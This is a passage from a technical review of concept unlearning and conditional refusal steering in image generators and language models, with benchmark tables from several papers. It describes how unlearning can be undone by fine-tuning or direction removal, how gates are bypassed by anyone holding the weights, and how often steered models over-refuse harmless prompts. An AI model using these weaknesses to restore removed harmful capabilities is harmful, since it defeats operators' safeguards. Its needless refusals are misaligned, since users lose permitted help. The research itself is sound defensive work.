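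These results may not hold for pairings, because a model that keeps both parts of a pairing may relearn it faster. Someone who has downloaded the parameters can also easily train for more than thirty steps.

Another of their experiments shows how widely a concept can spread through a network. They switched off 14 weights associated with "dog", but the model still drew dogs. Switching off 23 weights associated with Van Gogh did remove his style, but it also made unrelated pictures worse. Both concepts apparently depended on shared weights, as expected if features are in superposition.

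### Training an autoencoder to separate pairings

Sparse autoencoders can be used to edit a generator's activations without changing its parameters, but ordinary training does not encourage them to keep a pairing separate from similar ones. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) add this goal in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*. Their method, SAEParate, trains on activations from pictures with labelled objects and styles. An extra loss makes the latents for two pictures more alike if they show the same pairing, such as "dogs in cartoon style", and less alike if they don't. Mismatched pictures that share an object or a style count four times as much as other mismatches, so the training concentrates on the hardest distinctions.

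To erase a pairing, the method selects the few latents that are most active for that pairing relative to others. When one of them is unusually active during generation, the method multiplies its activation by a negative number.

Kim, Jung and colleagues tested this on UnlearnCanvas. In the table, "target removed" is the percentage of target pictures in which the edit succeeded. Style consistency and object consistency measure how well the edit preserves overlapping pairs.

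| Method | Target removed | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEParate | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 98.8 |
| SalUn | 42.2 | 62.5 | 70.9 | 87.3 |
| SAeUron | 63.0 | 17.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0 | 59.6 | 11.2 | 54.6 |
| ESD | 91.4 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 84.4 |
| UCE | 76.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 35.4 |

SAeUron uses an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so most of the difference between it and SAEParate probably comes from SAEParate's new training. SAEmnesia is designed to give each concept one latent, and Kim, Jung and colleagues adapted it to give each pairing one. The adapted version still badly damaged overlapping pairs, so assigning a latent to a pairing does not guarantee that switching that latent off will spare the pairing's parts.

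This comparison doesn't include COGFD, and the scores in the two papers can't be compared directly. For instance, ESD did much worse on overlapping pairs here than in Nie and colleagues' tests, although both used UnlearnCanvas. There is therefore no direct evidence that SAEParate separates pairings better than COGFD.

SAEParate is also demanding to set up. The operator has to run the generator to produce labelled activations for the target pairing and many similar ones, which would be illegal for some harmful content. Training the autoencoder for pairings took about 69 hours on a single high-end GPU, and the researchers tuned the strength of the edit separately for each target. Once trained, the autoencoder slows generation by only about 2%.

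The edit only suppresses the pairing, since anyone who runs the model without the autoencoder gets the original behaviour back. Kim, Jung and colleagues report that the method also worked against reworded prompts and attempts to restore erased concepts, and that a preliminary version worked on SD3.5 Medium Turbo, a newer generator.

They also tried a target closer to a harmful pairing, treating "naked woman" and "naked man" as separate concepts. Each is a true pairing of nudity with gender, and they could erase one while largely keeping the other.

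### Entangled concepts

Researchers have studied erasing single concepts in more detail, and some of their findings probably apply to pairings. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, checking for leakage and collateral damage. Leakage means that the concept returns through a prompt that doesn't name it. For example, after an edit erases "horse", the prompt "a jockey at the racetrack" may still produce a horse. Collateral damage means that the edit makes the model worse at generating related concepts, such as donkeys.

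They attribute both problems to overlap in the model's activations. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of a concept's region of activation space that also belongs to other concepts. They estimate κ at 0.27 for "castle" and 0.89 for "dog".

Their theorem gives a lower limit on collateral damage. Suppose an edit makes the target appear with a probability of at most ε, whatever the prompt. Let γ be the average distance by which it moves the activations for other concepts, and let L be the largest change in a concept's probability that a one-unit move can cause. Then

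γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

Reducing the target's probability from 1 to ε requires a move of at least (1 − ε)/L. If other concepts share a fraction κ of the target's region, the edit moves them too.

The proof makes the strong assumption that successful erasure moves every prompt whose activations fall in the target's region, so erasing "horse" would also move a prompt for a donkey. Wang and colleagues found that six existing methods behaved consistently with this assumption when they erased "horse". But an edit that used activations elsewhere in the network to distinguish the donkey from the horse might avoid the limit, so the theorem is better evidence about current methods than about all possible ones.

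The measurements fit the predicted trade-off. Across five targets, no method removed the target from more than 90% of direct prompts while keeping more than 80% of related concepts. STEREO, a method trained to resist attacks, removed 99.8% and reduced leakage to 3.5%, but it preserved only 18.0% of related concepts (from 32% for "castle" to under 2% for "dog"). SEOT, which edits the prompt's vectors during generation, preserved 85.1% but had 24.5% leakage.

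The same study independently tested TRuST. TRuST removed the target from 94.2% of direct prompts but preserved only 76.4% of related concepts, which is more damage than Mansi and colleagues' own results suggest.

Wang and colleagues did not test pairings. "Child with wine" presumably overlaps heavily with "child with lemonade" and "adult with wine", so its κ could be high. After erasure, the model could also still generate the pairing from prompts that name neither part, such as one for a champagne toast at a primary school. SAEParate removed 94% of its targets and scored above 90 on overlapping pairs, but its tests did not include indirect prompts like the racetrack one, and styles may be easier to separate from objects than one animal is from another. Still, the result suggests that high overlap with other pairs does not always make an edit destructive.

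### Losing what usually appears beside the target

An edit can also remove harmless things that often appear with the target. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that several methods for erasing nudity made the model worse at drawing people, even for the prompt "a person". Erasing Van Gogh's style tended to remove stars, and erasing the tench, a fish, tended to remove fresh water.

To measure this, they generated pictures of the harmless concept and counted how often CLIP ranked that concept above 80 unrelated object names. The unedited model scored 0.97 for "person". After nudity erasure, ESD scored 0.89 and UCE 0.83. AdvUnlearn, another method that trains against attacks, scored 0.36, and STEREO scored 0.11.

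General measures of quality can miss the problem. After erasing Van Gogh's style, the MACE method had a better FID than the unedited model, but its score for stars was 0.05.

The scores correlated well with human judgments (0.905). A check using SigLIP instead of CLIP was less convincing. Kim, Lee and colleagues write that AdvUnlearn remained the weakest method, but their table gives it the highest SigLIP score, 0.80, so either the text or the table is wrong.

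These experiments erased single concepts, but "a nude person" is a combination of nudity and a person. The operator wanted to remove only the nudity, but the edit also removed the person because the two so often appear together. When the target is a pairing, every example contains both parts, so this problem should be worse unless the training protects them.

ReCARE, the remedy from Kim, Lee and colleagues, would need a change before it could erase a pairing while keeping the individual concepts. It collects words that match pictures of the target, discards those too close to the target or irrelevant to it, and trains the model to preserve the rest. After nudity erasure, it scored 0.94 for "person". If the target were a pairing of "child" and "wine", those two words would be among the closest to it, so the filter might discard the concepts the operator most wants to keep. COGFD avoids this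 problem by taking the individual concepts from its graph.

### Attributes that move to another object

Erasing one object can change which features belong to the others. Dai, Zou and colleagues give the example of a yellow car beside a green tree. When a method called Semantic Surgery erased the car, the yellow remained and the tree turned yellow. The method subtracts the target's direction from the prompt's vectors, which weakens "car" but contains no information about which object "yellow" belongs to.

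One reported score measures how strongly the remaining object takes on the wrong attribute. The unedited model, which sometimes makes this mistake too, scored 35. Methods that change the weights scored between 52 and 61, and Semantic Surgery scored 82.

The paper's own method, HGSS, also leaves the generator's parameters unchanged. It uses a dictionary of word relationships to find every phrase that refers to the target. If the target is mammals, for example, it includes "poodle" but not "baseball bat". During the first 60% of the process, it adjusts the prompt's vectors so that each remaining attribute attends to the same region as its noun. This reduced the score for wrong attributes to 38, close to the unedited model's.

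Part of that improvement came from finding the target more accurately. The score was 42 with the first component alone and 72 with the second alone. The method erases a whole object and then tries to keep the other objects unchanged, so neither component specifically removes pairings.

The experiments concerned colors and similar attributes, but an edit that weakened "adult" in a prompt for the family dinner might move the adult's wine to the child in the same way. Testing only prompts that ask for a child with wine would miss this, so the operator would also have to test prompts in which someone else has the wine.

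## Removing harmful uses of a concept from language models

In language models, the combination to remove is often a concept and a harmful use of it. For example, a model that can explain chemical synthesis helps students and drug developers, but it may also help someone make a poison. Removing all knowledge of chemical synthesis would also remove the useful answers, so the goal is to remove only its harmful uses and keep others, such as in school lessons and safety manuals.

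The wording of a question may not show its purpose, a problem that mostly does not arise with pictures. A picture of a child with wine, for example, shows both parts of the harmful combination. If a student and a poisoner need to know the same reaction, removing that knowledge from the model removes it for both. The model can answer them differently only when the prompt reveals the purpose. An edit can remove knowledge selectively only if the harmful use requires something that the harmless uses do not.

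### Matched harmful and harmless texts

Unlearning benchmarks usually have a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. In older benchmarks, these sets are mostly unrelated. TOFU, for example, randomly divides facts about invented authors between the two sets. A model can do well on these benchmarks by losing everything it knows about a concept.

*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests for this. Kale and Harris started with a public collection of harmful requests and GPT-3.5's harmful answers. GPT-5 labelled the general concept behind each request, such as cybersecurity or disinformation, and two annotators merged the labels and discarded unclear cases. GPT-5 then wrote a harmless question and answer about the same concept, with a similar length and structure. For example, one harmful request is for a script that steals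 user data, and the matching harmless question is how to protect user data on a network.

The benchmark contains 2,583 matched pairs covering 68 concepts. Cybersecurity is the largest, with 302 pairs, followed by social engineering with 219. Kale and Harris left out concepts they considered harmful in themselves, such as bioterrorism, so the benchmark mostly covers moderate harms such as fraud.

They fine-tuned each model on both halves of the pairs, then used an unlearning method to remove the harmful half. To measure memorization, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of a text and compared the model's continuation with the original using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much wording two texts share in the same order. They also asked the model harmful and harmless questions based on the texts. GPT-5.4 scored the answers to the harmful questions for harmfulness and the answers to the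 harmless questions for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1.

Their main measure is contextual separation. For a concept c, it is

Sep(c) = Help(c) − Harm(c),

where Help(c) and Harm(c) are the average scores for questions about that concept. The overall score is the average over concepts, weighted by the number of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 300 pairs on cybersecurity and 100 on robotics. If a model scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmfulness on cybersecurity, and 0.3 for both on robotics, its separation is

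¾ × (0.6 − 0.2) + ¼ × (0.3 − 0.3) = 0.3.

The difference between the two scores is about 0 both for a model that produces gibberish and for one that answers harmful and harmless questions equally well. Readers therefore need the two scores themselves to tell these failures apart.

### Four unlearning methods

Kale and Harris compared four methods, all of which also train on the harmless texts to protect them:

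- Gradient ascent trains the model directly away from the harmful texts, as it does in image generators.
- SimNPO borrows from preference training, in which a model learns to favour some answers over others. It treats the harmful answers as rejected ones and penalises their likelihood.
- RMU disturbs the model's activations on harmful texts and keeps its activations on harmless texts close to what they were.
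- UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the probabilities of the harmful tokens.

They also trained two reference models from the original weights. They trained the retain-only model on only the harmless texts, and the refusal-trained model on the harmless texts plus a brief refusal for every harmful request. The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-3B, the smallest of the four models they tested.

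| Qwen-2.5-3B | Harmful memorization | Helpful retention | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| SimNPO | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| UNDIAL | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Refusal-trained | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
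| Retain-only | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

Gradient ascent cut harmful memorization from 0.63 to 0.11, but it also cut helpful retention from 0.67 to 0.18 and helpfulness from the original model's 0.33 to 0.08. Its low harmfulness score is therefore not evidence of a selective edit. Under the scoring instructions, incomprehensible answers received low harmfulness scores, so a broken model would also score as safe.

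SimNPO and RMU kept much more of the harmless material, but they left the model about twice as harmful as it had been before fine-tuning. In the other three models, harmfulness after either method was more than twice its original value. The models evidently kept some of what they had learned from the harmful texts.

The next table gives contextual separation for all four models, three sizes of Qwen-2.5 and one of Llama-3.1. Kale and Harris trained the reference models for only two of them.

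| Contextual separation | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| UNDIAL | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Refusal-trained | 0.34 | – | – | 0.43 |
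| Retain-only | 0.56 | – | – | 0.62 |

RMU separated the two uses best in three of the four models, and it improved as the Qwen models got larger. In the two cases where a comparison is possible, it achieved only about half as much separation as the retain-only model. The paper reports averages over three runs in its setup section but one run per setting in its limitations section, so a difference as small as 0.25 versus 0.26 means little.

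Refusal training beat every unlearning method on both models. The comparison favoured refusal training, because its training data included an example refusal for each harmful request and the test questions closely resembled those requests. Refusal training also only teaches a model to decline, so the model may still have the knowledge.

Separation varied widely between concepts, and the pattern depended more on the model than on the method. In Qwen-2.5-3B, all four methods did relatively well on anonymity and badly on surveillance. Automation was among the three best concepts for three of the methods in Qwen, but among the three worst for all four in Llama. Chemical synthesis was among the three worst for at least one method in each model. An operator therefore can't assume that a method that separates the uses of one concept will do the same for another concept or in another model.

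### Knowledge that the researchers put there

In these experiments, Kale and Harris taught the models new harmful material over ten passes through a known set of texts, then used the same texts to remove it. The results may not carry over to knowledge from a model's original training, because that knowledge comes from many documents, in many wordings, and the developer may not have a list of them.

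Fine-tuning on harmful answers may also have increased the models' compliance more than their knowledge. The original models already refused many requests, so their low harmfulness scores don't measure how much knowledge they contained. If fine-tuning mainly made the models refuse less, an unlearning method could score well by restoring the refusals, without deleting any knowledge.

The pairs may be easier to separate than real ones. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a model could tell them apart partly by style. Many of the harmless answers are about defence, such as recognising fake news rather than writing it. These pairs test whether a model can keep a nearby topic, but not whether it can keep the same knowledge for a different purpose.

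Kale and Harris did not test whether the harmful uses could be brought back. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning, or removing certain directions from the activations, largely undid RMU. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content when fine-tuned on separate, harmless data, whereas ideally a model retrained without the content would not. The paper identifies syntax as a hidden cause. This could be a particular problem for matched pairs, because Kale and Harris wrote the harmless texts to mirror the structure of the harmful ones. Further training on the uses an operator wants to keep might therefore revive the harmful ones, though nobody has tested this on ConceptGuard.

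### Editing one stored fact

Fact editing changes a single association between a subject and an attribute. The best-known early method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from 2022. It can make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome instead of Paris by changing one weight matrix in one layer.

ROME treats that matrix, W, as a memory. When the model reads the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the matrix receives a vector k, which identifies the subject, and produces Wk, which contributes information about it. ROME first searches for an output v* that would lead the model to say "Rome". It then replaces W with

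W′ = W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k.

C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, and its inverse has a role similar to whitening in LEACE. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. The added matrix has rank one, so it is the product of one column and one row.

For another subject with input vector k₂, the output changes by the same vector, v* − Wk, multiplied by

uᵀk₂ / (uᵀk).

This ratio is the fraction of the change that the other subject receives, so at 0 the edit has no effect on it. The Louvre may well have an input vector similar to the Eiffel Tower's, so the edit probably affects it more than it affects a species of fish.

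The edit can also affect other facts about the same subject. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model processes "Tower" before the words that show which fact the sentence is about, so the new output is also present when the sentence continues with the tower's height. For the edit to be selective, v* has to change the location the model gives without changing the height.

These two risks correspond to the two kinds of overlapping pair, and researchers test them separately. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) describes how CounterFact, a benchmark released with ROME, uses neighbourhood prompts to test closely related facts, such as where the Louvre is. The paper's stricter version, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement before the question, because mentioning the edit seems more likely to trigger side effects. For facts about the same subject, *A Comprehensive Study of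 Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test called relation specificity, which checks whether the subject's other attributes stay the same.

Later studies found that editing one fact can damage a model's other knowledge and abilities. In *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (2024), most methods added the new fact but significantly disturbed correct knowledge close to it. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) reports that unintended effects increase with the number of edits, and that editing can reduce a model's general ability. *COMPKE* (2025) cites several studies of damage to unrelated facts or reasoning. It also cites evidence that causal tracing, a common way of locating where a model uses a fact, doesn't always find the best place to edit.

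When one fact in a language model is edited, some related facts should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) gives the example that changing Lionel Messi's team may also require changing the league he plays in and the country where he lives. Related facts also matter when removing harmful knowledge. If an edit removes one step of a dangerous procedure but leaves the facts that imply it, the model may be able to work the step out. Removing those facts as well would damage their harmless uses.

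Fact editing is also better suited to changing a single association, such as the one between a named person and a home address, than to removing most harmful uses, which involve more than one subject or attribute. "Chemical synthesis for poisoning someone" covers many facts and requests, so an operator would need many edits, and their side effects would add up.

### Steering only when a condition holds

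Another approach, activation steering, leaves the stored knowledge alone and changes the model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations as it writes. Researchers derive a refusal vector by contrasting refusals with compliant answers. Adding this vector makes refusals more likely, but applying it on every input makes the model refuse harmless requests too.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST, which adds the vector only when the activations match a chosen condition. The rule is

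h′ = h + f(s)·α·v,

where h is the activation vector, v is the refusal vector and α sets the strength. The score s measures how closely h aligns with a condition vector c, such as one for hate speech. It is the cosine similarity between h and the projection of h onto c, which equals the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between h and c. (In practice, they also pass the projection through a nonlinear function.) The gate f(s) is 1 if s exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, although in some layers the comparison works better the other way round. A search over example prompts chooses the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison.

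In Hermes 2 Pro, CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. But the harmless prompts were general instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, so these results are little evidence of how well CAST separates harmful and harmless prompts that share a concept.

For a pairing, the gate should open only when both parts are present:

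f = 1 if s₁ > θ₁ and s₂ > θ₂, and 0 otherwise.

Here s₁ might measure "chemical synthesis" and s₂ "intent to harm". Lee and colleagues joined conditions with "or" and reversed them with "not", and the same kind of threshold can also express "and". This rule, like switching off a "wine" latent only when "child" is also active, works even in an additive code, as long as each part is readable. A single condition vector can sometimes do the same by adding both signals and setting a high threshold, but an unusually strong signal for one part could then open the gate by itself.

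### Rules that require several features

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, tested rules of this kind for detecting misuse, though not for steering. They trained a small network to detect 23 features in a language model's activations, including "threaten", "taxation" and "payment tools". They then wrote rules that combine the features. The rule for a scam in which the model poses as a tax authority is

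threaten ∧ taxation.

Each part is acceptable alone, since a novelist may need a threat and an accountant may need tax advice. The detector learned each feature from a separate set of about 300 examples, so the researchers could train it without examples of the combinations.

The rules were tested on Mistral-7B with 500 harmless conversations for each of nine kinds of misuse, all on closely related subjects. On average, the rules falsely flagged less than 0.5% of these conversations, a classifier trained on whole categories of misuse flagged 7%, and CAST flagged 60%. CAST did much better on unrelated prompts, which suggests that harmless conversations on related subjects are a harder test. However, GPT-4.1 wrote all the test conversations, and the rules did less well on some ordinary text, flagging 8.8% of conversations from one public collection and 0.8% from another.

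The rules also worked in other languages, although the training examples were in English. They detected 86% of the tax scams in English, 97% in Spanish and 98% in Mandarin. A rule based on activations may therefore cover rewordings better than one based on particular phrases.

However, the rules test whether features occur together without checking whether they belong together (binding). In these experiments, a feature usually counted as present if it had appeared anywhere in the conversation, so someone who asked for a threatening line of dialogue and later for help with a tax return could trigger the rule for tax scams. A shorter window would reduce such errors, but even a single sentence may mention a threat and a tax office that are unrelated. To test for binding, the gate would need something like the binding identifiers that language models use to match words.

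### How selective the steering is

Detecting a pairing is only half of the task, because the steering also has to change the output without damaging the rest of the text. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, found that methods such as CAST push every neuron in a layer whenever the gate opens, including neurons that carry no information about the target. Their method adds two tests for each neuron:

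h′ = h + α·g(h)·(m₁ ⊙ m₂(h)) ⊙ v.

The gate g(h) determines whether steering is applied, and ⊙ is again entry-by-entry multiplication. An entry of m₁ is 1 if the corresponding neuron reliably distinguishes the unwanted content from other content. An entry of m₂ is 1 if the neuron's current value is more typical of the unwanted content. Steering affects only neurons whose entries in m₁ and m₂ are both 1.

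The methods were compared at settings that reduced the model's general ability only slightly. In Gemma-3 4B, adding the two tests to DSAS, a method whose gate opens by degrees, reduced toxic continuations from 6.52% to 0.48%, while DSAS alone reduced them to 3.52%. Removing a concept such as "baby" or "football" was harder. With the two tests, the concept score was still between 49% and 61% of its original value, depending on the model and the gate.

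*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that determines separately for each token whether to change the model's activations. The method learns 800 recurring activation patterns and assigns each token to the closest one. It counts a pattern as harmful if the training responses that contain it are harmful more often than average. When the model produces a token with a harmful pattern, the method moves the activations towards the nearest harmless pattern. If a harmful use of a concept had its own pattern, this could work like an edit to a conjunctive code, except that it would replace the pairing instead of deleting it.

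The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset. The first column covers prompts that originally produced a harmful response. The second covers prompts that originally produced a safe response, which could be a refusal.

| Method | Harmful responses | Refusals where the original response was safe |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 87.3% | 24.8% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 0.0% | 96.5% |
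| CAST | 27.8% | 49.0% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 28.9% | 32.6% |
| TRACE | 30.6% | 25.4% |

TRACE reduced harmful responses about as much as CAST but caused almost no extra refusals. Across three models and two datasets, it changed the refusal rate by at most 1.2 percentage points. The share of harmful responses that remained ranged from 6.2% to 59.2%, so TRACE avoided extra refusals much more consistently than it prevented harmful responses. In three of the six cases, the steered text missed one of the researchers' four quality limits.

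Some methods try to avoid a separate gate. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes AlphaSteer, which learns a correction that depends on the input and has almost no effect on harmless prompts. If a network represents a pair of features as the sum of their vectors, a purely linear correction could not target only the pair, because a correction that leaves each vector unchanged also leaves their sum unchanged.

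### The detector sets the limit

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, separated the effect of steering from that of the detector in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model without attention layers. Steering every prompt reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 98% to 5%, but the model then refused 86% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. With a detector controlling the steering, the attack's success rate was still 5%, and the model refused 12% of those harmless prompts, the same as without steering.

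A much simpler system, which returned a fixed refusal whenever the same detector flagged a prompt as harmful, did just as well. The detector wrongly flagged 21% of a harder set of harmless prompts. The steered model refused 46.3% of that set and the fixed-refusal system refused 47.5%, so steering did little to correct the detector's mistakes.

A gate that opens only when it detects two features depends on two detectors. Suppose each detects its feature 95% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of inputs without it, and suppose their errors are independent. The gate then opens for 0.95² ≈ 90% of inputs that contain both features, 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 4.8% of inputs that contain only one, and 0.05² = 0.25% of inputs that contain neither. Requiring both features thus protects unrelated inputs very well, but it protects pairs that share one feature with the harmful pair hardly better than a single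 detector for the missing feature would. These are the pairs an operator most wants to keep, and a test on unrelated prompts would understate their false-alarm rate by a factor of about twenty.

Even a perfect gate would leave the pairing represented in the model, because CAST, GAPS and TRACE change activations during generation and leave the original weights unchanged. Anyone who has the weights can therefore run the model without the gate and get the harmful answer, much as restoring a single bias brought back a hidden feature in the small networks.
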